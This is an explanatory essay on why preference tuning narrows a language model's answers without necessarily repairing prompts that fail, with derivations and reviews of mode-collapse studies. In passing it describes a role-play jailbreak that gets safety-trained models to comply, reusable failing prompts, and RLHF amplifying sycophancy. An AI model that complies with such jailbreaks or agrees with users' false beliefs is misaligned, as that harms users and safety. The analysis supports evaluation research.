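# Why lower output entropy after alignment training leaves failing prompts failing

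## Prompts, sampled answers and two ways a failure can be rare

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. A chatbot's reply is one continuation drawn according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. Before release, developers usually put the model through preference tuning, which is further training that favours responses people rate highly, including refusals of dangerous requests. A well-known side effect is that the tuned model tends to give nearly the same answer each time someone asks it the same thing. Whether this makes the model safer depends on where its failures come from, even though a less random model seems to have fewer ways to go wrong.

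### From probabilities to a response

The model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The network gives each word a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". The software picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this pick to throwing a dart blindly at a line on which each word covers a stretch as long as its probability.

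The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Products like this shrink quickly as the reply gets longer. If the most likely word has a 45% chance at each of seven steps, the reply made up of those seven words appears about once in 270 samples. So even if the substance never changes, plain sampling rarely repeats a long reply word for word unless nearly every word in it is close to certain.

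Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" goes from 44% at temperature 1 to 59% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.1, while at temperature 100 the four words are almost equally likely. Their ranking is the same at every temperature. Greedy decoding is the limiting case as the temperature approaches zero. The software always takes the most probable next token, so the same model with the same prompt gives the same response every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners mostly avoid it for chat because the text is generic and repetitive.

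### Preference tuning, refusals and jailbreaks

Preference tuning starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. For a prompt that asks how to embezzle money, the accepted response might point out that embezzling is a felony and decline to help, while the rejected one might start by suggesting fake expense reports. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on such pairs to predict which response people will prefer. They then tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. According to a Georgia Tech lecture, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, used 33,000 comparisons for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the tuning. The tuning also penalizes the language model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference tuning. This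 KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the coefficient β sets its strength.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. β again controls how close the tuned model stays to the reference. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, treat RLHF and DPO as two versions of one technique.

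A refusal is a response that declines the request. Teaching a model to refuse can take little data. The same draft cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which mixing 500 safety examples into a large training set substantially reduced harmful output. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) includes one that asks the model to play a cocky genius who would never decline a question.

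### Entropy of the text and entropy of the outcome

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a set of probabilities is. For responses with probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

measured in bits. Suppose one model gives a single answer 97% of the time and three other answers 1% of the time each. Its entropy is 0.24 bits. A model with ten answers at 10% each has 3.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the answers in play, about 1.2 against 10. Temperature moves the figure in the expected direction: the four-word example has 1.75 bits at temperature 1 and 0.28 at temperature 0.1.

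Output entropy is the entropy of a model's distribution over possible response texts to one prompt. Narrowing is a fall in that entropy after training.

Safety testers mostly don't care about the exact wording of a response. They use a judge, either a fixed rule or a second model, to label each response good or bad. The main judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) is a list of 30 stock refusal phrases. A response that contains any of them counts as a refusal. Any other response counts as a successful jailbreak, provided that it is at least ten characters long and isn't an error message or a block by the provider. This rule mislabels a response that opens with an apology and then complies as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words as a jailbreak. Judges based on meaning make mistakes too. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026),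 in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared their automated labels with a human's on 200 responses and found 80% agreement.

Outcome entropy is the uncertainty about the label alone. If a response to some prompt is bad with probability $p$, the outcome entropy is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at one bit when $p$ is one half. The two entropies can come apart completely:

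| Responses to one harmful request | Output entropy | Chance of a bad response | Outcome entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different refusals, 10% each | 3.32 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different harmful answers, 10% each | 3.32 bits | 1 | 0 |
| One harmful answer at 97%, three more at 1% each | 0.24 bits | 1 | 0 |
| One refusal at 50%, one harmful answer at 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 bit |

A model can always refuse, or always comply, while wording its answers in many ways. A judge with a fixed rule gives each text only one label, though different texts can share a label, so outcome entropy never exceeds output entropy. Very low output entropy on a prompt therefore means that the model almost always refuses or almost always complies, but it does not show which, because the outcome entropy formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$.

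Something like the table's first row shows up in practice. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* describes two styles of refusal in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash: a flat statement that it cannot help, and a reply that plays along with the role but gives away nothing useful. The paper compares two training methods, and both leave the model with a mix of the two styles. The method that trains on specific output tokens seems to produce less varied refusals than the method that works on the model's internal representations, though the comparison is qualitative and the paper's explanation for it is tentative.

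### Failure probability

A prompt's failure probability is the chance that a sampled response to it is bad. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls this query risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it elicitation probability. It depends on the model, the decoding settings and the judge as well as the prompt. Nobody observes it directly. Five clean samples in a row are consistent with a failure probability of zero, but a prompt with a failure probability of 10% also produces five clean samples 59% of the time.

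A failing prompt is one whose failure probability is at least one half, so a bad response is at least as likely as a good one. This cut-off is a convention. It isn't needed under greedy decoding, where every prompt has a failure probability of exactly 0 or 1.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose two models each give a bad response to 0.1% of all requests. In the scattered model, every prompt has a 0.001 probability of failing each time a response is sampled. These failures have sampling-space rarity, meaning they are rare because each prompt causes them in only a small share of samples. In the concentrated model, one prompt in a thousand fails every time and the rest never fail. This is input-space rarity, where failures are rare because few prompts cause them.

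A test that draws prompts at random and samples each one once cannot distinguish these models, however large the test is. Each trial fails with probability 0.001 in both, so a million trials produce about 1,000 failures either way. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly does distinguish them. If a tester runs a prompt that has just failed another hundred times, the scattered model has roughly a 10% chance of producing at least one more failure, while the concentrated model fails all hundred times. If the tester instead runs a thousand random prompts a thousand times each, the scattered model will fail at least once on about 632 of them and the concentrated model on about one.

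Ranking the models by outcome entropy is slightly misleading, because the two fail equally often. Entropy is 0.011 bits on every prompt for the scattered model and exactly zero on every prompt for the concentrated one, which makes the concentrated model perfectly predictable.

Jones and colleagues' measure of behaviour frequency distinguishes the two models. It is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at one half, that share is zero for the scattered model and 0.1% for the concentrated one. Their aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad response when each query in a set is sampled once, averages 63% in both models for a thousand random queries.

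The difference matters most when someone is trying to make the model fail. No prompt raises the scattered model's failure rate above 0.1%, so an attacker has to keep resampling, with a 63% chance of at least one failure in a thousand tries. An attacker who finds one bad prompt for the concentrated model can reuse it and share it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) say rare inputs are worth worrying about because they can become much more common when the mix of prompts shifts, and jailbreaks are deliberate shifts of this kind. The concentrated model's 0.1% failure rate therefore depends on the current mix of prompts as well as on the model.

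Wu and Hilton study input-space rarity alone. They run small models at temperature 0, so the input fully determines the output, and estimate the probability that a random input produces a particular output token, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Angell and colleagues hold the query fixed and estimate the chance of a harmful output, which for some queries appears only after 10,000 samples or more. At a million queries a day, even a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query leads to one harmful output a day on average.

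Tests on harmless arithmetic show how concentrated real failures can be. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school word problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by swapping names and numbers. In one problem, a fraction of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model run at low reasoning effort, came from versions in which that fraction was 2/7. In one such version, the model had to find two sevenths of 84 and answered 12 instead of 24. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of clustering in two other models, but at different numbers. Their method favours this result, because scoring the majority answer over several samples filters out one-off errors.

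Most real models probably have both kinds of failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on elementary tasks and traced roughly half of the shortfall in its strictest reliability score to prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half to prompts it got wrong only sometimes. A single overall failure rate doesn't show this split. When Broadwater and Broadwater increased the samples per prompt from five to 150 on a small Qwen model, the share of unsafe responses stayed at about 7.5%, while the number of prompts seen to fail doubled from 771 to 1,554.

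The two kinds of failure also respond differently when majority voting reduces randomness. If a system draws three samples and takes the majority verdict, the scattered model's failure rate drops from one in a thousand to about three in a million. The concentrated model's rate stays at one in a thousand, because on a bad prompt all three samples are bad. Voting outvotes stray bad samples without changing the model's probabilities. Preference tuning does change them, so it could suppress stray bad samples, move a prompt from bad answers to good ones, or do some of each. Which of the two kinds of failure does training remove when it makes a model less random?

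## How preference tuning narrows the answers to one prompt

Tracking the probability of each possible response to a single prompt shows what training removes. For the usual form of preference tuning, a short formula gives the probabilities that training aims at, and it explains much of the narrowing. But some experiments have found more narrowing than the formula predicts, and some models lose most of their variety before preference tuning begins.

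### The probabilities that training aims at

Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability that the reference model gives to response $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the tuned model's probability, and $R(y)$ for the reward, which in RLHF is the reward model's score. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, which grows as the tuned model moves probability onto responses that the reference model rarely gives.

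A little algebra turns this trade-off into a single target. Taking $-\beta$ outside the sum gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log \pi(y) - \log\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\right)\right]$$

The products inside the last logarithm don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z$, makes them a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

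With this definition the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the tuned model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best tuned model is $\pi^*$, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{R(y)/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. DPO's derivation starts from the same optimum, so in theory the optimum applies to both DPO and RL with a KL penalty.

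Suppose the reference model has four possible responses to some prompt. The formula gives these targets:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 40% | 37.7% | 7.6% | about 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 30% | 31.2% | 15.6% | about 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 20% | 25.4% | 76.8% | about 100% |
| D | 0.2 | 10% | 5.7% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| Output entropy | | 1.85 bits | 1.79 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.00 bits |

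At β = 1 the penalty is strong and the tuned model stays close to the reference. At β = 0.01 response C has all but about three billionths of the probability, even though B is a decent answer that scores only 0.2 less. The ratio between any two responses shows why:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

The relative likelihood of two responses after training depends exponentially on their difference in reward divided by β, so a small β magnifies small differences. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, if two responses were equally likely before training, one that scores 0.1 higher ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If responses are sorted into good and bad, the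 same exponential factor also governs how far training moves a prompt's failure probability.

β also settles which response wins when the better one is rarer. In the table, C overtakes A once β falls below about 0.43. GX-Chen and colleagues checked a prediction of this kind in a small simulation with two high-reward regions, where the better region was the less likely one under the reference model. The formula put the switch at a β of about 0.13, and the optimized model did switch somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

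If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at any β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers the case where an automatic checker marks every response as right or wrong. As β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference model with its wrong responses removed and the remaining ones scaled up. In a toy example, five responses have probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and the last two are wrong. The target gives the three right responses 20%, 44% and 36%. Entropy falls from 2.26 bits to 1.52, but the right responses keep their relative proportions.

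The formula doesn't guarantee that entropy falls. Suppose a reference model gives one poor stock answer 90% of the time and ten good answers 1% of the time each. Removing the poor answer raises the entropy from 0.80 bits to 3.32. The answers narrow when the reference model already gives many acceptable responses and the reward ranks them finely, or when the reference model strongly favours one acceptable response.

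### A target with a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, argue that these two conditions are normal. They consider the model that training would produce with unlimited computing power and no optimization errors. Under common settings, that model often has only one likely response. When the penalty is weak and rewards vary, a single peak forms because the exponential magnifies the differences in reward. When rewards are equal, a single peak in the reference model remains after training, because a response that starts out 15 times as likely as another with the same reward stays 15 times as likely. Lowering β doesn't change that ratio.

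They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which was also the more likely answer before training.

That result seems to go beyond the formula. With equal rewards, the target keeps the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs overshot the target unless that model already answered 1 nearly every time.

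In a second experiment, the predicted collapse barely appeared. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations with a learned reward model, then counted functionally distinct answers to a set of creative questions. The model averaged 4.01 distinct answers before this training. It averaged 3.96 after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt, and 3.88 after training with a similar algorithm called RLOO. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25. Training often stops long before it reaches the optimum, so a model can still give varied answers even if its target distribution has a single peak.

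As a remedy, the same paper changes the reward so that every response above a quality threshold has the same probability in the target distribution. This cancels the differences in probability that the reference model assigns to good answers. In the number task, many runs with this reward learned to produce 1s and 2s about equally often. A KL penalty therefore allows a diverse target, but developers have to design the reward to produce it.

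### Why training can overshoot

In Dymetman's explanation, the overshoot happens because a network with a fixed set of parameters usually can't reproduce the target exactly, so training produces the highest-scoring distribution the network can reach. At small β, the score depends mostly on how often the response is right. In Dymetman's example, one imperfect model keeps the target's proportions among the right answers but is wrong 7% of the time. A second is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single right answer. The first is much closer to the target by most people's measure of closeness, but with these numbers the second scores higher once β is below about 0.06.

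Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes. If $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is the amount by which its reward beats the current average, then in their idealized model

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Two equally good outcomes have the same $a$, but the more common one has a larger $p$ and so gets a larger push. This increases its lead, which makes the next push larger too.

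Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, whatever the KL penalty. That seems too strong, because their equation describes only the reward term. Adding the penalty changes the optimum to one that keeps the reference model's probability ratios between equally rewarded outcomes. The push toward one equally good outcome over another also weakens as the worse outcomes disappear, because the average reward approaches that of the good ones. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, give a counterexample from a simulation with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions. GRPO covered both regions at every positive penalty strength they tried. A different method, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer guides the model's own attempts, collapsed onto one region at every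 strength. So the feedback loop is probably a real pressure during training, but a penalty can hold it back, at least in simple problems.

The reward itself can be biased toward whatever is already common. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work that identified a bias toward typical text as a root cause of mode collapse. The formula shows how a small bias of this kind would act. Suppose raters add a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the score of every response, so that familiar wording scores slightly better. The target is then proportional to

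$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If α equals β, the bonus squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two equally good responses, so a response that was 15 times as likely as another becomes 225 times as likely. At β = 0.001, an α of only 0.001 does this. Even when raters consider two answers equally good, their slight preference for more familiar phrasing could therefore leave the model almost never giving the less familiar one.

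### Counting the plausible next tokens

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how much narrower the outputs of released, tuned models are than those of their base models, which have only learned to predict text. The tuned models had gone through supervised training on example responses, and many had also gone through preference tuning, so the comparison covers the whole tuning process.

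Their measure is the branching factor, the effective number of tokens that the model is choosing between at each step. If the responses to a prompt have total entropy $H$ in natural-log units and are $N$ tokens long, it is

$$B = e^{H/N}$$

A model whose 100-token responses have 100 bits of entropy has a branching factor of 2, as if it chose between two equally likely tokens at each step. Yang and colleagues estimated branching factors from 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1. At each step, they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The models came mainly from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and the tasks included answering exam questions, writing news and stories, and continuing random strings.

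The branching factor was roughly two to five times lower in the tuned models. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where tuning in some cases cut the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. If those figures held for five tokens in a row, the base model would have about 250,000 plausible openings and the tuned model two or three. Tuning also changed the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

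Some narrowing happens within a response and has little to do with tuning. As a model writes, its earlier words constrain what can follow, and the branching factor tends to fall in both base and tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped but then generally fell again as the model continued. Tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early part of the decline steeper.

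Yang and colleagues also tested whether tuning builds new, narrow patterns or leads the model into patterns it already has. A base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of each response. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word instead. Most of these substitutions came early in the response, and a short opening in the tuned model's style was enough to quickly lower the base model's branching factor. The researchers conclude that tuning mostly steers the model toward stylistic openings, such as "Sure", and that the predictable continuations were already in the base model. The design slightly favours this conclusion, because the substituted words replace the choices about which the base model was least certain. Still, the smaller model contributed only scattered words, so it can't have supplied the narrow continuations.

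Sampling settings should matter less when the branching factor is low, and this held on the science and engineering questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Moving from a cautious setting to unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 cut the 70-billion-parameter base model's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, but the tuned version's only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Accuracy fell much more in a smaller tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

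On some prompts, no practical temperature restores the variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose uniformly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some targets, the favourite's raw score exceeded the alternative's by more than 14, which makes the favourite over a million times as likely. At temperature 2 it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

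The branching factor is an imperfect measure of variety because it is based on tokens, so it counts two wordings of the same idea as two branches. Because it is an average, it also can't distinguish a model that chooses among four openings and then has no choice from one that makes two 50–50 choices in a row. The 50 samples miss some rare continuations, which makes the absolute values too low, but the ratios between a base model and its tuned version should be more reliable.

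### RLHF or supervised tuning

In 2022, a forum post reported that text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, gave almost the same answers repeatedly. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it put much of its probability on 97. OpenAI had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example responses token by token. The examples were human-written responses and top-rated model samples. Before this was known, the post attributed the narrowing to RLHF, as did other early observers. A later post found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, did not concentrate its probability on 97. On a handful of other prompts, no model consistently had the lowest entropy.

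Those posts tested very few prompts and mostly looked at the next token. After they were published, people continued to associate mode collapse with reinforcement learning. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists mode collapse among the effects of reinforcement learning and cites several studies that found less varied samples after this training.

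A model family with published checkpoints allows a better test, because researchers can measure variety after each training stage. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, across 15 tasks. They drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6. For their main measure, they converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distances between pairs. This measures variety of content rather than output entropy directly.

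All the checkpoints descend from one base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, and its supervised stage uses about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models. The Instruct line answers directly and learns from a broader mix of sources. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Averaged over the 15 tasks, each stage changed diversity by the following share of the base model's level:

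| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The effective number of different responses among the 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On school maths problems it was only 1.3. On a story-writing task, the Think model's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more alike in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model chose the finished model's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

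These figures suggest that the first stage applied to a varied model removes the most variety. The supervised stage had already removed most of the variety in the Think line, so DPO had little left to remove. The Instruct line had more variety before DPO and lost more of it. This fits the formula, in which the reference model's probabilities carry over into the target, so a narrow reference model gives a narrow tuned model even if the reward scores all answers equally.

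The Instruct line's supervised stage starts from a Think model that had already been through supervised training, not from the base model, so the 38% loss is a partial recovery from the 62% loss. The RL-Zero result doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of narrowing, because none of the lines in the table went through RLHF with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The RL-Zero runs mostly rewarded maths, code and instruction following, and the resulting models solved only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

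The training stage that narrows answers most varies across model families. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on a story-writing task for OLMo-2, an earlier generation. Supervised tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 13-billion-parameter model DPO had the larger effect, 25.6% against 14.9% for supervised tuning. They also examined a separate set of open checkpoints that included PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in much early RLHF. Supervised tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. From that same starting model, PPO and DPO, the main alternative to RLHF, each lowered it to 2.17, so the two methods narrowed the answers equally by this measure.

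*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that a study by Liu found the opposite pattern from the Think line, with supervised tuning preserving diversity and DPO reducing it. After DPO in that study, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, had answers that all meant the same thing. But on a set of competition maths problems, *TMS* (2026) found that supervised training on one worked solution per problem sharply reduced the variety of final answers, while reinforcement learning kept much more of it.

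Much of this disagreement may come from the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised tuning can move a model's diversity toward that of its target, widening a model that is too narrow and narrowing one that is too wide. On that account, millions of examples from two similar teachers would produce a narrow model, and a broad mix of sources would produce a wider one. Karouzos and colleagues read their results the same way. Preference tuning then reduces whatever variety is left after supervised tuning. The Olmo lines differ in more than the number of teachers, so this explanation is likely but not demonstrated. It still fits the evidence better than blaming RLHF or supervised tuning alone.

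### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A fall in diversity can be an improvement if the missing responses were wrong. To separate the removal of errors from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 responses to a prompt and then among only the correct ones. The part of the loss that also appears among correct responses is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

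The split varied a lot between tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, about 83% of the loss was real narrowing. On maths it was 57% to 64%. On two coding tests, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval, where nearly all of the lost variety consisted of broken programs. But the HumanEval figure depends on how one compares programs. When compared by structure, the Think model's correct solutions had also become more alike.

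On the school maths problems, tuning made correct answers far more common but somewhat less varied. The base model got about 8.5 of its 16 responses right, with the equivalent of 1.7 different solutions among them. The finished models got about 15 right, with the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.6 solutions. Suppressing the Think model's reasoning before it answered lowered its accuracy on hard tasks but didn't restore the variety, which suggests that the narrowing is in the weights, not the reasoning format.

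The uniformity also limits how much majority voting can improve accuracy. Voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy on school maths by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model gained less partly because it had little room to improve and partly because its samples were so similar. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered the accuracy of every model in the study, because the samples often converged on the misconception that the question was designed to test.

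## Why narrowing does not by itself repair a failing prompt

Preference tuning can remove nearly all the variety in a model's answers to a prompt without changing the share of bad ones. How much the answers narrow depends on how finely the reward ranks individual responses. The failure probability changes only if the reward favours the good responses as a group over the bad ones, or the reverse. The formula for the optimum lets us calculate the two effects separately. The example prompts that follow are invented, and their numbers are calculated from the formulas, not measured on real models.

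### Variety among the good answers and among the bad

Sort the possible responses to one prompt into good and bad, and let $p$ be the failure probability. The output entropy then has three parts:

$$H = h(p) + p\,H_{\text{bad}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{good}}$$

The first part, $h(p)$, is the outcome entropy. $H_{\text{bad}}$ is the entropy among the bad responses alone, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, and $H_{\text{good}}$ is the same for the good ones. This decomposition is a standard property of entropy and holds exactly for any model, so $H_{\text{bad}}$ and $H_{\text{good}}$ can both fall to zero while $p$ stays the same.

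Suppose a model fails on a prompt 90% of the time and has 100 possible bad responses and 100 good ones, equally likely within each group. Training then shrinks each group to two equally likely responses. Output entropy falls from 7.11 to 1.47 bits (4.93 to 1.02 nats), but the model still fails 90% of the time. Real narrowing is usually milder. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, measured a fall from about 3.4 to 1.8 effective responses.

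A full repair of the same prompt looks very different:

| Model | Failure probability | Output entropy | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 100 bad and 100 good responses | 90% | 7.11 bits | 0 |
| Narrowed: 2 bad and 2 good responses | 90% | 1.47 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Repaired: 100 good responses | 0% | 6.64 bits | 3.32 bits |

The repaired model keeps almost all of its output entropy. The narrowed model loses most of it and ends up further from the reference model, but is no safer. So neither the fall in entropy nor the distance from the reference model shows whether the prompt has improved.

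An ordinary reward could produce a model very close to the narrowed one. Suppose raters care only about polish, and two of the bad responses and two of the good ones are polished enough to score 0.8 higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, the formula gives these four responses 98.4% of the probability, and the bad pair is still nine times as likely as the good pair.

### The odds multiplier

To find the new failure probability, add up the optimum's probabilities over each group. The bad responses get a total proportional to $p$ times the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ among them, where each response counts according to its probability under the reference model. The good responses get $1-p$ times the same average among them. Dividing one total by the other cancels the constant $Z$:

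$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times M, \qquad M = \frac{\text{average of } e^{R/\beta} \text{ over bad responses}}{\text{average of } e^{R/\beta} \text{ over good responses}}$$

Here $p'$ is the failure probability after training and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of failure before training, so a 90% failure probability means odds of 9 to 1. If the odds multiplier $M$ is 1, the failure probability doesn't change, however much the answers narrow.

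In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive an equivalent result for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They show that tuning makes sycophancy more common on a prompt exactly when $M$ is greater than 1. (Their β is the reciprocal of the penalty strength, so a large β means strong tuning.) In the Bayesian reading of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, $M$ acts as a Bayes factor, which multiplies prior odds to give posterior odds. These multipliers accumulate over training. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards and idealized updates, each update adds to the logarithm of the odds of success and therefore multiplies the odds.

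A failing prompt stops failing when its new odds are below 1, which requires

$$M < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a prompt that fails 90% of the time, $M$ has to be below 1/9. For one that fails 99.9% of the time, it has to be below 1/999. If all the bad responses earn one reward and all the good ones earn a reward that is higher by $\Delta$, then $M = e^{-\Delta/\beta}$ and the condition becomes

$$\Delta > \beta \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

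At β = 0.1, the good responses need an advantage of 0.22 to bring the first prompt's failure rate below one half, and an advantage of 0.69 to do the same for the second.

The following four prompts each have one reward for bad responses and one for good responses, with β = 0.1:

| Failure before | Difference in reward | M | Failure after | Outcome entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | good responses 0.8 higher | 0.0003 | 0.3% | 0.47 and 0.03 bits |
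| 90% | none | 1 | 90% | 0.47 and 0.47 bits |
| 90% | bad responses 0.3 higher | 20 | 99.4% | 0.47 and 0.05 bits |
| 2% | good responses 0.3 higher | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.14 and 0.01 bits |

Training repairs the first prompt and makes the third one worse. In both cases it removes nearly all the uncertainty about the outcome, so a tester who looked only at entropy would count both as successes. The average failure probability over the four prompts falls from 68% to 47%, almost entirely because of the first prompt. $M$ can realistically be near or above 1, since raters sometimes prefer the bad answer and the training data may contain nothing like the prompt.

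With only one reward per group, the formula leaves the variety within each group unchanged. If raters also reward polish, and polished responses are equally common among good and bad responses, the answers to all four prompts narrow but the failure probabilities stay the same as in the table. The amount of narrowing and the size of $M$ can therefore vary independently.

Repairing a failing prompt can make its outcome less predictable for a while, so a rise in outcome entropy can be a sign of improvement. When β is very large, the first prompt's failure rate stays near 90%. As β decreases, the failure probability falls to 50% at a β of about 0.36, where the outcome entropy is one bit, about twice its starting value. The outcome becomes predictable again only at lower values of β.

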